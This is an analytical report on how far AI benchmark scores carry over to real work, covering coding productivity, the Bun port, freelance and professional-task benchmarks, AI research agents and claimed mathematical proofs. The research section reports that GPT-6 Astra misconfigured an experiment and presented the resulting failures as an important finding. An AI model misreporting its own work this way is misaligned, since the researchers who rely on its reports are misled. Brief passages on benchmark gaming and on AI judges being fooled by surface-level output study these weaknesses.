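Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect would be 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% gain. Their main estimate for the company, using this method, was a 46% gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither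 statistically significant, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The extra code was not obviously worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers did not open more bug fixes than new features after merging AI-written code. But people commented on only about a fifth of the changes, so some faults may have gone unnoticed.

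The age of the code may help explain why this study and METR's first trial had different results. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. METR's developers worked on mature projects that they knew very well. Old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, so the AI may have lacked context it needed. But the newer collections also used more modern technology, and models may have been trained on more code like it.

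Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, downloads did not rise to match.

Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 36 are coding and 64 are design, review and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, a 180% increase, the release takes 64 + 36 / 2.8 = 77 hours. The team can then make 100 / 77, or 1.3 times, as many releases, which matches the 30% increase that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. The match is only illustrative, since 180% is the top of a range and some of the extra code may have been useless. A human expert who coded 2.8 times as fast would also be limited by the 64 hours of other work.

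Review is one such bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer's load doubled. Most of the reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported more pull requests, and said that low-effort AI-written ones from newcomers added to the pressure. If reviewers have to reject these submissions because the code is poor, the delay is partly due to the AI's limited ability and not only to a shortage of reviewers.

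### The port of Bun

The best-known large programming job done by AI is the port of Bun, an Anthropic-owned program for running JavaScript code. Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language without changing its behaviour. AI ported Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is about 48,700 lines a day. An engineer would have to read about 100 lines a minute to get through them all in an eight-hour day, so the supervision must have depended mostly on automatic tests. Nobody designed this job as a benchmark, and it produced working software on a scale that human teams would normally plan for months. This is good evidence that skill on programming tests carries over to real programming.

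The job also suited AI unusually well, because the old program defined almost everything the new one should do, and the engineers could run both and compare the results. With less to copy from, models do worse. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, models have to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and can work for weeks. In July 2026 the best model scored 56%. A product that does not exist yet is harder still, because someone first has to decide what it should do.

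### Two tests of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with professionals on work that people would pay for, but in February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how the two benchmarks differ.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | 1,320 tasks devised by experts in 44 occupations | 240 projects that freelancers had already completed |
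| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets and emails | 3D models, videos, music and designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Context supplied | Everything the task needs | Everything the task needs |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | The AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it |

The freelance projects take people four times as long, but this cannot explain much of the difference in scores. Longer coding tasks are harder for AI, as METR's time horizons show, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update on the index, found that models did not do worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music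 or test a fast-moving video game, which are quick jobs for a professional.

The kind of output probably matters more. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) studied about 400 evaluations of early attempts and found poor quality in 45.6% of the results, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One failed video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Many of the mistakes happened because the agents couldn't check their own visual or audio work. *BabyVision* found the same kind of weakness with picture puzzles.

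GDPval and the index also differ in their standard of judgement. An expert comparing two reports for GDPval can prefer the better one even if a client would send both back. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far GDPval's judges took a customer's point of view rather than responding to surface qualities. For the index, at least three people judge whether a client would accept each result.

Both tests supply everything a task needs, so different context is not the explanation. They also avoid most organisational bottlenecks, since nobody has to wait for a colleague or a permit. A low score on the Remote Labor Index is therefore better evidence of missing ability than a disappointing result inside a company would be. But the index leaves out teamwork and any project that requires talking to the client, which makes a high score less informative about whole jobs.

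### How much the scores have risen

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, or from 6 of the 240 projects to about 38. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the top score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists no later models, so the newest systems' scores are unknown.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents had an hour for each project and little of the software that professionals use. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each result until it approved the result or the money ran out. The three newest models were all tested this way, so the comparison among them is fairer, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50. The Center for AI Safety set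 the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per token.

The latest GDPval figure that compares AI with people is still GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% from February. Artificial Analysis now publishes ratings for newer models on the public GDPval tasks, but these only compare the models with one another. Zhu found that the ratings correlate almost as closely with academic benchmarks as with other tests of professional work. They therefore add little independent evidence that benchmark scores carry over to jobs.

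Those ratings depend on an AI judge, which can make them seriously inaccurate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its own index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older AI models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.3% that human judges gave. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was badly misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software.

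Automatic checks without an AI judge can also fail. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks, which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. A developer could improve its score on such a test without making its agents more useful to an airline.

### When a good score is still a failed job

Epoch AI tested six models on work its own employees do. The 11 tasks included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and the models had to find the context they needed, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised the work on every task.

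The models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything requiring taste or judgement. Given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Because the model had the examples, the problem looks more like a lack of ability than a lack of context. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard either.

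A calculation shows why benchmark scores can rise for a long time before anyone can hand a job over to an AI. Suppose a job has 20 requirements, the client rejects work that misses any of them, and misses occur independently.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average score | Jobs the client accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

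If misses were independent, raising the score from 65% to 90% would make little difference to the client, but raising it from 95% to 99% would more than double the number of usable jobs. Real misses are not independent, so the number of usable jobs rises less steeply in practice. There is also a gap between partial credit and completed work on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional workflows. GPT-6 Astra gets 73.1% when partly finished work earns credit, but completes only 42.6% of the tasks.

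The continuum view can thus explain why useful work may lag behind better scores. If it is right, tasks should also cross the threshold one after another, and one of Epoch AI's tasks already has. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. Dropping tasks that AI can do keeps the average score down, so future averages may understate progress.

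If the different-kind view is right, the last few requirements will be those that need judgement, and models will keep failing to meet them. The results so far fit this view too. The way to tell the views apart is to see whether the same models that gain points on coding and data analysis also begin to meet the requirements for taste and judgement.

Even if AI's work were accepted on a full set of tasks, that would not amount to doing a job. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* gives the example of a professor who teaches, does research, fills out reports and reads. If AI takes over one of these tasks, the professor's time shifts to the others. Something similar may be happening among freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger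 budgets and more hours.

### Research

The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's measurements of how often its coding agents complete research tasks for its staff. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but at only 29% of jobs building environments for training and testing models.

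These are real tasks, so the rise is evidence that benchmark gains carry over to real work. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The 46% figure understates the progress if they started assigning harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned to assign the tasks agents do well. The help is also expensive, with the median researcher using about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October.

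Researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and thought they were better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue. One doubted that this advantage would last long.

Outside the company, Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, then asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

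Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have memorised the answers. But there were only two papers, and the judges had spent months on their own approach to each question, which may have made them hard to please. Leading AI conferences also reject most submissions. It would help to give the same questions to doctoral students new to the topic and have the same judges assess their papers without knowing who wrote them.

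At Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about what those models could do. This is harder to excuse than a mistake caused by missing context, because GPT-6 Astra had set the limit itself. A competent researcher would have checked the limit before reporting the finding.

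### Open problems in mathematics

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but Epoch AI found that, with a fixed budget, it solved only 2 of 68 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The other models tested solved none.

The two numbers differ partly because they come from different kinds of problems. Someone had already solved every FrontierMath problem, since marking requires a known answer, whereas the Erdős problems were all unsolved and some may be beyond current mathematical methods. Most professional mathematicians would probably solve none of the 68 on a similar budget, so solving only 2 doesn't show that the model lacks an ability that ordinary experts have. With so few successes, the rate on problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%.

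The low number shows that a nearly perfect benchmark score is a poor guide to how quickly a model will produce new mathematics. A FrontierMath problem is guaranteed to have a solution within reach, but part of a mathematician's skill is judging which questions are worth attempting without that guarantee.

AI companies have made much larger claims, and outsiders have confirmed few of them.

| Claim | Source | Verification |
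|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems | OpenAI | The company's own statement at launch |
| An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* | A company claim from September 2026, reported without an outside check |
| Claude helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | Zvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* | A claimed formal proof, which he had not yet examined in November 2026 |

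Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The institute requires a published solution that mathematicians still accept two years later, so neither claim could win a prize before late 2028.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, so a computer can check its steps. But Lean cannot confirm that the theorem means what mathematicians intended. If someone defines a term slightly wrongly, the computer may accept a valid proof of a much easier statement. People therefore have to check the definitions, which may fill only a few pages even when the proof fills thousands.

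If either result holds up, contamination could not explain it, because no training data contained the answer. The result would be very strong evidence that progress on mathematics benchmarks carries over to mathematical research. Like the port of Bun, though, it would be a success in the kind of work that a computer can check.
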